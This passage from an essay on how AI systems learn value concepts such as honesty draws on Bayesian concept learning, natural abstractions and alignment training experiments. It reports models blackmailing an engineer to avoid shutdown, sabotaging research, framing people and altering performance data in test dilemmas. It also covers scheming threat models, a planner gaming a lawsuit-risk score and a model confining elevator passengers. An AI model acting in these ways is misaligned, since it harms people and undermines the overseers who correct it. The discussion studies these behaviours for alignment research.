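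Suppose the first agent thinks in terms of temperature. The second agent may use a different quantity, but that quantity must also account for everything the two halves share. This includes the temperature, because either half reveals it. So the second agent's quantity determines the temperature, and a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural quantities guarantee a translation. The second agent might use a complete description of the left half, or of the right half. For the first agent's concept to be translatable in both cases, each half alone must reveal it.

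The theorem allows for small errors, and few real concepts meet its conditions exactly. In one example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, both batches will almost certainly contain more heads than tails, so "which side the coin favours" is approximately natural. If it lands heads 51% of the time, each batch has only about a 73% chance of a majority of heads, and one batch is a poor predictor of the other. For some observations, no natural quantity exists, even approximately.

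This gives developers a principled reason not to expect gronesty from a learner, since no summary of what matters far away would include the date on which labelling stopped. It gives them less reason to rule out the rival concept in the vault example, the labeller's belief about the diamond. That belief affects what she says, what she writes and whether she calls the police, so it is a good candidate for a natural abstraction too. The diamond's real location may be a worse candidate. With a perfect fake in place, nobody can work out the location from the camera image, so the location fails the second condition whenever the image is one of the parts.

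### Learning from four numbers

Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Psychologists have studied how learners might then use the examples to choose among those meanings. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Tenenbaum told eight people that a computer program accepted some whole numbers up to 100 and rejected the rest. He showed them a few numbers that the program accepted, and they judged how likely it was to accept others.

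When the only example was 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two close to certain and everything else close to impossible. The examples don't require this, because all four are also even and below 80.

Tenenbaum explains the jump with what he calls the size principle. If the examples are random draws from a concept that covers |h| numbers, the probability of any particular series of n examples is

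P(examples | h) = 1/|h|^n.

There are 50 even numbers up to 100, so under "even numbers" the series 16, 8, 2, 64 has a probability of 1/50⁴, or one in 6,250,000. There are seven powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so under "powers of two" it has a probability of 1/7⁴, or one in 2,401. The series is therefore about 2,600 times more likely under "powers of two", since it would be a strange coincidence for four random even numbers all to be powers of two. The ratio was only about 7 after the first example and about 51 after the second.

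Size cannot be the whole explanation, however. "All powers of two except 4 and 32" covers just five numbers, and the four examples are 3.8 times likelier under it than under "powers of two". Under a concept containing only the four examples, they are 9.4 times likelier than under "powers of two". A learner that relied on size alone would therefore memorise its examples and accept nothing else. Tenenbaum's model avoids this because it considers only 5,083 of the more than 10^30 possible sets of numbers: the 5,050 unbroken ranges, such as 16 to 23, and 33 sets with a familiar arithmetical property, such as the primes. Tenenbaum left the others out because people would not find them plausible. The model matched people's judgments closely, but the match depended heavily on this choice of concepts.

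The size principle also assumes that the examples are drawn from the concept. Suppose that someone else had picked the four numbers and asked the program about each. Under both rules, the program would accept all four, so its replies would favour neither rule. A question about 10 would separate them, but only if someone thought to ask it. Similarly, in labelled comparisons, the developer usually supplies both answers, often from a language model, and the labeller marks the better one. She didn't draw either answer from the concept, so the size principle gives no reason to favour a narrower concept.

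Examples that the labeller writes herself are closer to what Tenenbaum had in mind. Suppose she writes ten honest answers that all cite a source. If a quarter of honest answers cite sources, ten chosen at random would all do so about once in a million times, so a learner that uses the size principle would infer that she wants honest answers with citations. That would be a mistake if she cites sources only out of habit. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow the principle more often when someone makes clear that the examples come from the category, but not consistently even then.

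### Concepts from human text

A language model resembles Tenenbaum's subjects more than it resembles Yudkowsky's blank network. During pretraining, before it is trained on any comparisons, it learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. That writing is full of people accusing each other of lying, making excuses and arguing about whether a half-truth counts as a lie. A model can hardly predict it well without learning how people apply the word "honest".

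If pretraining supplies the concepts, far fewer comparisons are needed to pick out the intended one. If a model has a million concepts ready for use and each label rules out half of those remaining, twenty labels would leave one. Yudkowsky's 2^(2^65,536) concepts are still possible in principle, but nearly all of them have no chance of being learned.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to counting concepts at all. They criticise an argument that training will probably produce schemers, AI systems that behave well only in order to gain power later. According to that argument, there are more ways to be a schemer than to be well-meaning, because schemers can do well in training with almost any goal, while well-meaning systems need rather specific ones. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that networks almost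 never generalise, since a network that generalises has to compute a rather specific function, while one that merely memorises its training data can do anything on new cases.

They apply the parody to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. The training data contained 992 problems. A function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting a new problem right. But the trained network generalised to problems it had not seen.

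Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. The team rewarded networks for failing on new cases and produced some that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on everything else. These networks lay close to the ones that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new cases.

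This is a good answer to anyone who treats every function that fits the data as equally likely, as Arvan's argument comes close to doing. It is weaker against a rival that is also a sensible generalisation, such as "the answer the labeller believes", which would pass a test like the one for addition. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that how learned patterns carry over to unfamiliar situations remains a major open question.

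Some direct evidence suggests that language models generalise from labels as people do. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave models a task that an earlier team designed for people. The learner sees sets of coloured shapes, finds out which of them are "wudsy", and then labels the next set. There were 112 rules, from "blue" to "the same shape as a yellow object". On the simpler rules, which mention only an object's own features, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the last quarter of the objects correctly, and people labelled 93.2% correctly. On rules that relate an object to others in its set, GPT-4 scored 73.7% and people scored 79.2%. The models have no built-in logic, but they predicted people's answers at least as well as the best earlier theory, which does have logic built in.

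Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. Its labels agreed with its stated rule about 96% of the time. But even for the simpler rules, the last rule it gave was equivalent to the true one in only 44% of cases. In one case, an object was wudsy unless it was a circle that was not blue. GPT-4 gave the rule as "rectangle or triangle", which fits 93% of the labels and fails only on blue circles. A separate statistical model, built to imitate human learners, made the same mistake. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may well do better, but the difference between labelling well and having the right rule still matters here. The experiment also used colours and shapes, which are not much like honesty, and it did not test whether reward models trained on the same value comparisons agree with each other.

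### Having a concept and acting on it

The main reply to this whole view is that a system can have a value concept, and answer questions about it correctly, without the concept guiding what it does. A con artist, for example, understands honesty very well but deceives people anyway. A language model that explains why molecular smiley-faces are a bad idea has shown that it has the concept, but what it would do with the power to make them depends on what training has taught it to pursue.

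*Magical Categories* is partly out of date on this point. Yudkowsky described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good" to a machine, and language models have evidently learned a good deal about those boundaries. But he also imagined that Hibbard succeeds, and that the machine learns exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The machine makes people smile by pleasing them while it is weak, then wires their faces into permanent smiles once it is powerful. It has the right concept of a smile, and the error was to make smiles the goal.

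Pretraining also supplies concepts the developer doesn't want. A model can learn "what this person believes", "what sounds honest" and "what people approve of" from human writing as well as it can learn "honest". Twenty labels can single out one concept in a million only if every other concept conflicts with at least one label, and on easy videos "honest" and "believed by the labeller" always give the same label. Hibbard ran into a similar problem in 2004, after revising the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then mass-produce things that resemble a programmer saying yes.

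Wentworth is fairly hopeful about the first step but much less hopeful about the second. *Alignment By Default* estimates a chance of about 70% that systems trained for prediction will contain a simple representation of human values. If they do, it estimates a chance of only 10–20% that training on human feedback leads a system to act on that representation, so the chance of both is roughly one in ten. Wentworth has since limited the claim about representation to the things people value, such as trees or other people, and is less sure about values themselves.

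The second figure is low because feedback records what labellers did, so a model of the labelling process will always fit it at least as well as a model of what the labellers value. Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough to point to the system's existing concept of human values, but too noisy for the system to work out how the labels really came about. Wentworth admits that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions.

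Suppose that, in the vault example, pretraining gives the learner initial odds of a thousand to one in favour of honesty over agreement with the labeller. In the earlier calculation, each label on an undetected fake shifted the odds by a factor of 19 towards agreement. Three such labels shift them by a factor of 6,859, which more than cancels the initial advantage, and five would cancel odds of a million to one. If the developer leaves out the hard videos, however, this learner still favours honesty, whereas the earlier learners were left with a tie. The view can therefore work if pretraining favours the intended concept and the labels contain almost no systematic mistakes. The first condition is a guess, since human writing contains plenty of both concepts.

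Belrose and Pope think the reply wrongly assumes that a system stores a goal in one place and a general ability to achieve goals in another. Training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from separate parts, so they see little reason to expect this division. They think a goal is just a convenient description of how a system behaves. They compare the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. Every snap fits "it aims at flies" and "it aims at small black dots" equally well, so Fodor thought natural selection could never determine which one the frog is after. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no fact about the frog's aim beyond how it behaves. They conclude that if a system behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet, it aims at the right thing in every sense that matters.

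That answers the worry about hidden goals that never affect behaviour, but the difficulty now lies in the phrase "every situation it is likely to meet". The learner is likely to meet thieves with good fakes, and the two concepts then lead to different behaviour, whether or not anyone calls either of them a goal.

An example from Belrose and Pope shows another way a learned concept can fail. A hospital's planning system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the system would pick something like cleaning the operating room repeatedly and never performing the surgery. They offer this as evidence against scheming, since the system doesn't blackmail anyone. But the second program had learned a workable concept of a risky operation from past cases, and the plan that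 scored best on it was still useless to the patient.

### When the learner and the labeller see a situation differently

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner has at least the labeller's concepts. *The Pointers Problem*, a forum post on Wentworth's work, considers a learner that lacks them. People talk about depression as a single condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. An AI system might understand every one of these problems in detail but have no concept that groups them together, while the people who want it to end depression can't think about it in any other way. The system should be able to help them better than they could help themselves, but what they want doesn't correspond to anything in its model of the world. It might try to convince them that depression has gone, or use their cruder model and lose the benefit of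 its own. A translation between the two models would be better, but according to the post, a good one may not exist.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses the opposite case, in which the learner draws a distinction that the person doesn't. In its example, a woman wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked, and assumes that she does too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

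Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal. They compare an observer who takes the construal into account with one who assumes that the person sees everything, and they give a limit on how differently the two observers' resulting policies can perform:

difference ≤ γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward for a single step, γ is the discount factor, and D measures how far the person's expectations about the results of an action can differ from the truth. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that D is 0.01, a slight misunderstanding. If γ is 0.9, the most anyone can earn in total is 10 points, and the limit is 0.9 points. If γ is 0.99, the most anyone can earn is 100 points, and the limit is 99. So for someone who plans far ahead, the formula allows a small difference in how the two see the world to ruin almost everything the observer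 tries to do for her.

They also tested this in simulated mazes with two goals, one pink and one yellow. Some blocks had shortcuts through them, but some of the simulated walkers treated those blocks as solid. One of these walkers preferred the pink goal but could reach it without a shortcut in only one of three mazes, so it went to the yellow goal in the other two. A program that inferred only the walker's preferences confidently concluded that yellow was worth more. A program that inferred preferences and construal together got the right answer. When 100 people watched the same paths, their judgments were much closer to the second program's.

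Labellers can be in the same position as the walker, as was the evaluator who missed a vulnerability in some code. A second piece of code, in which the evaluator spotted the vulnerability, helped explain the mistake, just as the maze where the walker could reach the pink goal without a shortcut helped explain the walker's paths. If reaching the pink goal had required a shortcut in all three mazes, "prefers yellow" and "doesn't see the shortcuts" would have explained the paths equally well. The labeller in the vault never provides a case like that maze or the second piece of code.

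## The view that the concept must be stated and explained

The labeller in the vault cannot knowingly give an example in which a fake fools her, but she can easily describe one. She can write, "Tell me where the diamond is, even if I would believe a different answer." That instruction covers the case of the swapped diamond correctly, which none of her labels can do. Proponents of this view therefore think developers should tell the learner what the concept is and why they care about it, and use examples mainly to illustrate it.

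### What words add to a label

A stated principle covers cases that nobody has labelled. In the toy problem with sixteen kinds of answer, no plan could guarantee a full ranking in fewer than 45 comparisons. A developer can give the whole ranking in one sentence: "Prefer accurate answers, then break ties in favour of sourced ones, then polite ones, then brief ones." That sentence carries about 44 bits of information, while a label, as a choice between two options, carries at most one. But the sentence is only this informative to a learner that already has concepts such as "accurate" and "polite".

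A labeller's reason can make an ambiguous example useful. Suppose she prefers a short, polite answer with the right dose of a medicine to a long, rude one with the wrong dose. Her label is consistent with a preference for brevity, politeness or accuracy. If she adds that the rejected answer could have poisoned someone, her explanation shows that accuracy mattered. It also gives some indication of how she would judge answers she has never seen, such as one that gives the right dose in a unit people often misread.

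People can be wrong about their own reasons. A labeller who leans towards longer answers may sincerely say they chose them for clarity. Some developers write out the principles in a document called a constitution or a model specification. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they try to explain the rules they do give because they think unexplained constraints generalise less well.

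Their example is a rule that the model must always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person. A model trained to follow it might infer that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. In most conversations, "care for this person" and "protect yourself" would lead to the same recommendation. When the recommendation doesn't serve the person, only "protect yourself" fits the rule, so the training would favour the wrong concept.

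Askell and Carlsmith expect their document to be unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in places, and in those cases they want the model to use "its best interpretation of the spirit of the document". This makes the document evidence of what its writers intend, not a definition of "honest" or "helpful". Labels are also evidence of intention, and a learner that has both can check one against the other. If labellers prefer a confident falsehood although the writers ask for honesty in the document, the learner has grounds to suspect a mistake. With the labels alone, it would have to assume that the labellers intended the preference.

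Developers can also use written principles to produce comparisons. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model reads two responses and picks the one that better follows a principle, and its choices then serve as labels for further training. Each label comes from a stated concept, but if the learner is trained only on the labels, a rival concept may still fit all of them. To benefit from the wording of the principle, the learner has to be trained on it directly or on text that contains the reasons for the choices.

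### Refusals with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) come close to testing whether reasons matter. Anthropic had found in 2025 that models from across the industry sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The team looked for training that would stop Claude models from doing this and would carry over to other situations. Most of the experiments used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the dilemmas, so these models could not have read about the dilemmas.

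The main tests give the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The team generated many scenarios with a structure similar to the tests and collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model refused that option. Although every transcript was an example of correct behavior, training on them only reduced the rate to 15%.

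The team then kept the same kind of scenario but gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote the responses. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules but leave the decision to people. The team removed the instruction before training. The model refused in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of what it could have done. In one, it has the chance to alter performance data in response to an unfair comparison with another system. It points out that this would falsify records and plans to raise the unfairness through proper channels. Training on the best set of these responses cut the rate to about 3%.

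Someone who sees only the refusals can't tell why the model refused. It may have thought that blackmail wrongs people, or it may have had an urgent task and never considered blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues report that the first set of responses tended to ignore the chance to misbehave. Both explanations fit 10,000 refusals, but they predict different behaviour when the assigned task itself requires something unethical.

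The first set contained about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Adding ethical reasoning expanded it to about 85 million tokens and brought the rate down to about 1%. The team then got the same result with only 3 million tokens of conversations that were much less similar to the test scenarios. In these, the user faces the dilemma and the model advises them. For instance, the user could reach a reasonable goal by getting round someone's oversight. Training on this advice would have helped little if the model had merely learned to recognise the test scenarios. The model trained on it also did better on a broader set of automated tests than models trained on near-copies of the dilemmas.

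Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the near-copies, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods.

The advice experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, however. In the last step of preparing the data, a model reread each conversation with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the advice to match it. When the team skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. The unrewritten advice came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution, so it probably contained reasons too. Rewriting may have improved those reasons, but it may also have improved the recommendations. The same problem applies to the refusals, because the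 extra instruction could have changed more than the explanations.

In a result that concerns comparisons more directly, training on refusals selected by Anthropic's RLHF preference model (another name for a reward model) worked even less well than training on the plain refusals. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in these dilemmas. Most of Anthropic's training for helpfulness and harmlessness had used ordinary chats, in which a model has no tools and no opportunity for blackmail.

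### Learning from documents

A developer can also explain a concept without any examples of the model's own behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, and on fictional stories in which AI characters behave well and the narration describes how they decide. Training on a large collection reduced blackmail in their test from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The models also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

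OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports less encouraging results. The team worked with three models about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose a good action, including why the systems avoid the alternative, a second on as many documents about systems that choose a bad action, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning.

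On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models scored in the expected order. When they worked as agents on more realistic tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the model with the bad examples did better than the model with the good ones. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaviour may make it more salient, which could help a model learn good behaviour later.

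The two results don't strictly conflict. OpenAI's documents were invented cases, not explanations of a specification for the model itself, and the team left out safety training to measure the documents' effect alone. Anthropic trained its models on its documents and then gave them at least some training in good conduct. Still, training a model on many stated reasons can leave its behaviour in realistic tasks almost unchanged.

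### Pairs that differ in one fact

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, combines a specification with carefully chosen examples. A model reads the specification, adapted largely from Claude's constitution, and writes its own training tasks in pairs. The tasks in each pair differ in one fact, which changes what a good assistant should do.

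In one pair, an assistant manages the data of an ecological monitoring project and works faster if it keeps old data at hand. A researcher asks for an analysis that combines old and new data, and the project lead approves it. In one version, the lead also lets the assistant keep the old data for later questions. In the other, the lead approves only that analysis and does not let the assistant keep the old data afterwards. An assistant that always keeps the data gets the second version wrong, and an overcautious one that always discards it gets the first wrong. An assistant has to attend to what the lead authorised to get both right.

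The method therefore changes one circumstance on purpose to show what produces the behaviour. In the earlier examples, the extra maze and the second piece of code made the same kind of change. Each task also has grading criteria. One in the first version requires the response to cite the lead's authorisation as its basis for keeping the data, so a response can lose marks for its reasons even if it does the right thing.

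The model checks each pair before using it. The sample good response must meet the criteria, and each sample bad response must fail the criteria it was written to fail. Neither the criteria nor the good response may contradict the specification. The model must also fail at least one criterion when it attempts the tasks, because otherwise it would learn nothing from the pair. This process produced 7,137 pairs.

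The model then wrote sixteen responses to each task, given the specification. Zhang and colleagues kept the response that met the most criteria among those that fully complied with the specification. They trained the model on these responses and the reasoning behind them but left out the specification, so that the model had to learn to apply it without seeing it.

They tested the method on Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model. In the Agentic Misalignment test, the model handles email for a fictional company that is about to replace it, and it has opportunities to blackmail people, leak secrets and commit murder. A second test, AgentHarm, measures how far a model carries out harmful requests and how well it completes harmless tasks with the same tools.

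| Training | Misaligned acts, Agentic Misalignment (%) | Harmful requests, AgentHarm (lower is better) | Harmless tasks, AgentHarm (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.1 | 22.6 | 76.6 |
| Constitutional AI | 35.3 | 26.0 | 78.3 |
| STAR-1 | 27.2 | 16.3 | 65.3 |
| Deliberative alignment | 11.6 | 15.5 | 71.8 |
| SIGMA | 3.8 | 14.8 | 76.7 |

STAR-1 is a curated set of safety examples that other researchers made with the help of stronger models. For constitutional AI, the model criticised and revised its own responses using the specification. For deliberative alignment, it learned from responses in which it had reasoned about the relevant parts of the specification. Both methods used the same specification as SIGMA but simpler tasks, without matched pairs or criteria. Deliberative alignment alone reached 11.6%, so most of the fall from 79.1% didn't require the pairs. The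 pairs, the criteria and the selection of responses together account for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the specification. The full version has chapters on safety, ethics and helpfulness, with explanations. A version without the helpfulness chapter reduced misalignment the most, but the score on harmless tasks dropped to 66.8. A version with only the helpfulness chapter reduced compliance with harmful requests only slightly. When they kept only the titles of the principles, misalignment fell by less. They conclude that a balanced specification with explanations works best.

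A developer could fairly conclude from these results that a specification should be detailed, but not yet that it has to give reasons. A version that replaced the explanations of values with detailed subrules performed about as well as the full one. Bare titles performed poorly, but they lack both reasons and detail, so their results don't show which omission was responsible.

Much of the improvement also depended on the model reasoning before it acted. Without this reasoning, the trained model's rate of misaligned acts rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, though the original model's rate, also without reasoning, was 84.0%. In one transcript, the trained model quoted clauses of the specification from memory.

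Kutasov and colleagues mainly used demonstrations and documents, and Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations that the model selected with its own criteria, so neither team worked with comparisons made by people. Their results make it plausible that reasons would help a reward model too, but testing this would require collecting comparisons with and without reasons. The main tests also used fictional scenarios, and Zhang and colleagues note that models may recognise when they are being evaluated.

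### Rules for applying rules

A model that reasons from a written principle still has to decide what the principle requires. He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an elevator and gave it Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. Passengers mentioned a strict lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed unaware of it then got in and asked for the lobby. The model locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. It later released them after deciding that holding them longer would do more harm than good. It applied the law both times, but it gave infection more weight than confinement at first and less weight later.

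To measure how common such differences are, He and colleagues had five openly available models judge whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the cases. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85% of cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might agree more often, but in each case all five were given the same rule and the same response.

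Legal systems have long dealt with this problem, and the team borrowed two of their remedies. Judges follow canons of interpretation, such as reading a statute narrowly or in the light of its purpose. The five models usually agreed more often on the five most disputed rules when the team gave them all the same canon. The effect depended on the rule, and some canons didn't help.

The other remedy comes from legislatures and government agencies, which clarify vague statutes. The team rewrote a rule until different readings of it gave the same verdict. To measure disagreement, it had one model apply each rule under twelve canons and calculated the entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average for "minimize overall threats to humanity" was 0.413, about the same as an 11 to 1 split in every case. After the team changed the rule to "prioritize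 actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average fell to 0.033, equivalent to one such split in every twelve or thirteen cases.

Agreement of this kind can come from changing what the rule requires. He and colleagues replaced a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty with one that they must not promote or condone it. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, but it breaks the old one, read literally, because it doesn't discourage torture. They acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee what the rulemaker intended. For example, five judges who all took "honest" to mean "what the labeller believes" would agree perfectly about the diamond, even if the rulemaker meant something else.

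Wittgenstein describes a more general form of this difficulty in section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations*. If every action fits a rule under some interpretation, the rule doesn't determine what to do. A canon of interpretation doesn't solve this, because an instruction to read rules broadly can itself be read broadly or narrowly. The labeller's sentence about the diamond has the same problem. A learner might take "where the diamond is" to mean "where the camera shows it", and Kripke's sceptic could find a quus-like reading for any explanation she added.

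The problem also arises in practice during training. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) claim in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that a written norm is only an input to a trained system, and that the behaviour scored in training shapes how the system follows it. Suppose the developer gives the reporter the labeller's sentence but scores its answers only on easy videos. A reporter that takes the sentence as she meant it will earn the same scores as one that takes it to mean "say what she believes". The scores therefore don't show which concept the reporter has learned, even though the labeller named the right one.

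### Understanding without interpreting

The best reply to the regress comes from the same section of Wittgenstein's book. *The Paradox in PU § 201*, by Johannessen, recounts that most Wittgenstein scholars attacked Kripke's reading and accused him of forgetting the second part of the section, where Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding. Wittgenstein says there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call following the rule or going against it from case to case. Johannessen takes Wittgenstein to be attacking the idea that an interpretation must always come between an expression and its meaningful use.

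McDowell (1984) defends a similar reading, on which the regress starts only if we assume that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, argues instead that §201 undermines itself and so can't commit Wittgenstein to any definite view of rule-following. But the reply can be right even if Wittgenstein didn't hold it.

Wittgenstein's grocer, who is given a slip for five red apples, is an ordinary example. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (Hauptli, 2014) quotes the passage in which Wittgenstein writes about him that "Explanations come to an end somewhere". The grocer learned to count, and he counts out the apples without choosing an interpretation of "five". An explanation would help him if he had misread the slip, but he doesn't need one that rules out every possible misreading.

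The labeller's sentence can succeed by the same standard. It has to steer the learner away from the much more likely rival, "what the labeller believes", but it doesn't have to exclude gronesty, quonesty and every other invented concept. The advice experiment gives this reply some support. The model learned from discussions of other people's dilemmas and then behaved better in its own, without a further rule for applying the advice to itself.

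The reply assumes that the learner reacts to explanations roughly as people do. The grocer learned to count from people who corrected him, and he shares most of their habits. A language model learned from people's writing instead, so it is an empirical question whether it understands the labeller's sentence as she meant it. A developer who states the concept must therefore hope that the learner already has suitable concepts. But she relies less on luck than if she used labels alone, because if the learner understands both "honest" and "believed by the labeller", she can say which one she means.

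Someone who explains the concept to a learner can test whether it has understood. She can write a story in which a thief has swapped the diamond and the guard suspects nothing, then ask what an honest reporter would tell the guard. A learner that answers "The diamond is gone" has understood the explanation. But the answer doesn't show that the learner will report a swap it detects in a real vault when nobody else knows.

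There will also be cases that the writers of a specification never considered. If they had not decided whether an assistant should correct a dying patient's comforting mistake, for example, a fuller explanation of "honest" could not convey a decision about it. Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to follow the spirit of the document in such cases, which leaves part of the decision to the model.

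## The view that the concept should be left open and asked about

If a specification's writers have not decided whether an assistant should correct a dying patient's comforting mistake, the assistant could ask them before acting. Some researchers want learners to treat value concepts in general this way. The learner keeps every concept that fits the labels, acts cautiously where those concepts conflict, and asks people about the cases that distinguish them.

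### What one good question is worth

Suppose a learner has two candidates, "the more honest answer" and "the longer answer", and gives each a probability of 50%. In a thousand labelled pairs, the more honest answer is also the longer one. Both candidates predict every label equally well, so by Bayes' rule each still has a probability of 50% at the end. The learner then shows a labeller a short honest answer and a long dishonest one. She applies her own concept correctly 90% of the time, and she picks the short one. The probability that she means honesty rises to

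(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A second separating comparison with the same result raises the probability to 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%. The opposite result would have returned it to 50%. The calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent. If the same feature could mislead her both times, the second answer raises the probability less.

Whether the second question is worth asking depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that acting on the right concept gains 10 points, acting on the wrong one loses 10, and doing nothing scores 0. After one answer, the learner has a 90% chance of having the right concept, so acting is worth 9 − 1 = 8 points on average. A second question can't improve on this. If the new answer agrees with the first, the learner acts as it would have anyway, and if it disagrees, acting is worth no more than doing nothing.

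If acting on the wrong concept loses 100 points, acting after one answer averages 9 − 10 = −1 points, so a cautious learner does nothing. If it asks again and acts only when the two answers agree, it averages 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.1 points. It should ask again if doing so loses it fewer than 7.1 points.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what people value, calls one version of this approach concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as safely extending a concept from the narrow setting in which people defined it to a more general one. It is meant to deal with model splintering, in which the features or concepts behind a goal break down as the world changes.

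In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong gives the example of an AI system that gets rewards for images of smiling people. These images all have the word "happy" written on them, while images of unsmiling people have the word "sad". The system later becomes able to change the text, so the word no longer reliably matches the expression. Armstrong thinks the system should then generate both candidate concepts, "smiling" and "labelled happy", instead of continuing with whichever it happened to learn.

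In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a simple video game. In training, the coin that earns the reward is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" fit the rewards equally well. They then placed the coin at random. An ordinary agent reached it in 59.13% of levels, little better than the 55.50% for a program that always moved right. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it.

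The team's own algorithm explored 50 of the new levels without rewards and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A cautious agent that maximised the average of the two reached the coin in 65.42% of levels. The agent could also show a person one picture of success under each candidate and ask which was correct. That single answer, followed by some further training, raised the figure to 71.70%, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so others cannot easily check how it found the right two candidates.

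Averaging the candidates' scores is one way to be cautious, but it can still lead to a reckless choice. Suppose one plan scores 100 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, while another plan scores 40 under both. The first plan has the higher average, but it is nearly worthless if the second candidate is right. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the scores instead, which gives 4.6 for the first plan and 7.4 for the second. This works when the candidates give high scores to different things that can coexist, such as art and human lives.

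Averaging fails when one candidate is the reverse of another. Filan's example is a relative of "grue", in which a high bank balance is good until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and bad from then on. After that point, this candidate and the ordinary one average to zero, so the system would give the balance no value. Armstrong replies that we should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at them, as we do in science. For every candidate that reverses at that point, there is also one that doubles the value of the balance. If the ordinary candidate assigns the balance a value of r, averaging r, −r and 2r gives two thirds of r, which still favours a high balance. But Armstrong is also willing to add a rule by hand that values don't reverse for no reason, in which case the developer, not the labels, has excluded gronesty.

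### Classifiers that disagree on purpose

Ordinary training produces only one candidate, so the learner has nothing to compare it with. Training several networks separately often doesn't help, because they tend to pick up the same simple feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes DivDis, a method that makes them differ.

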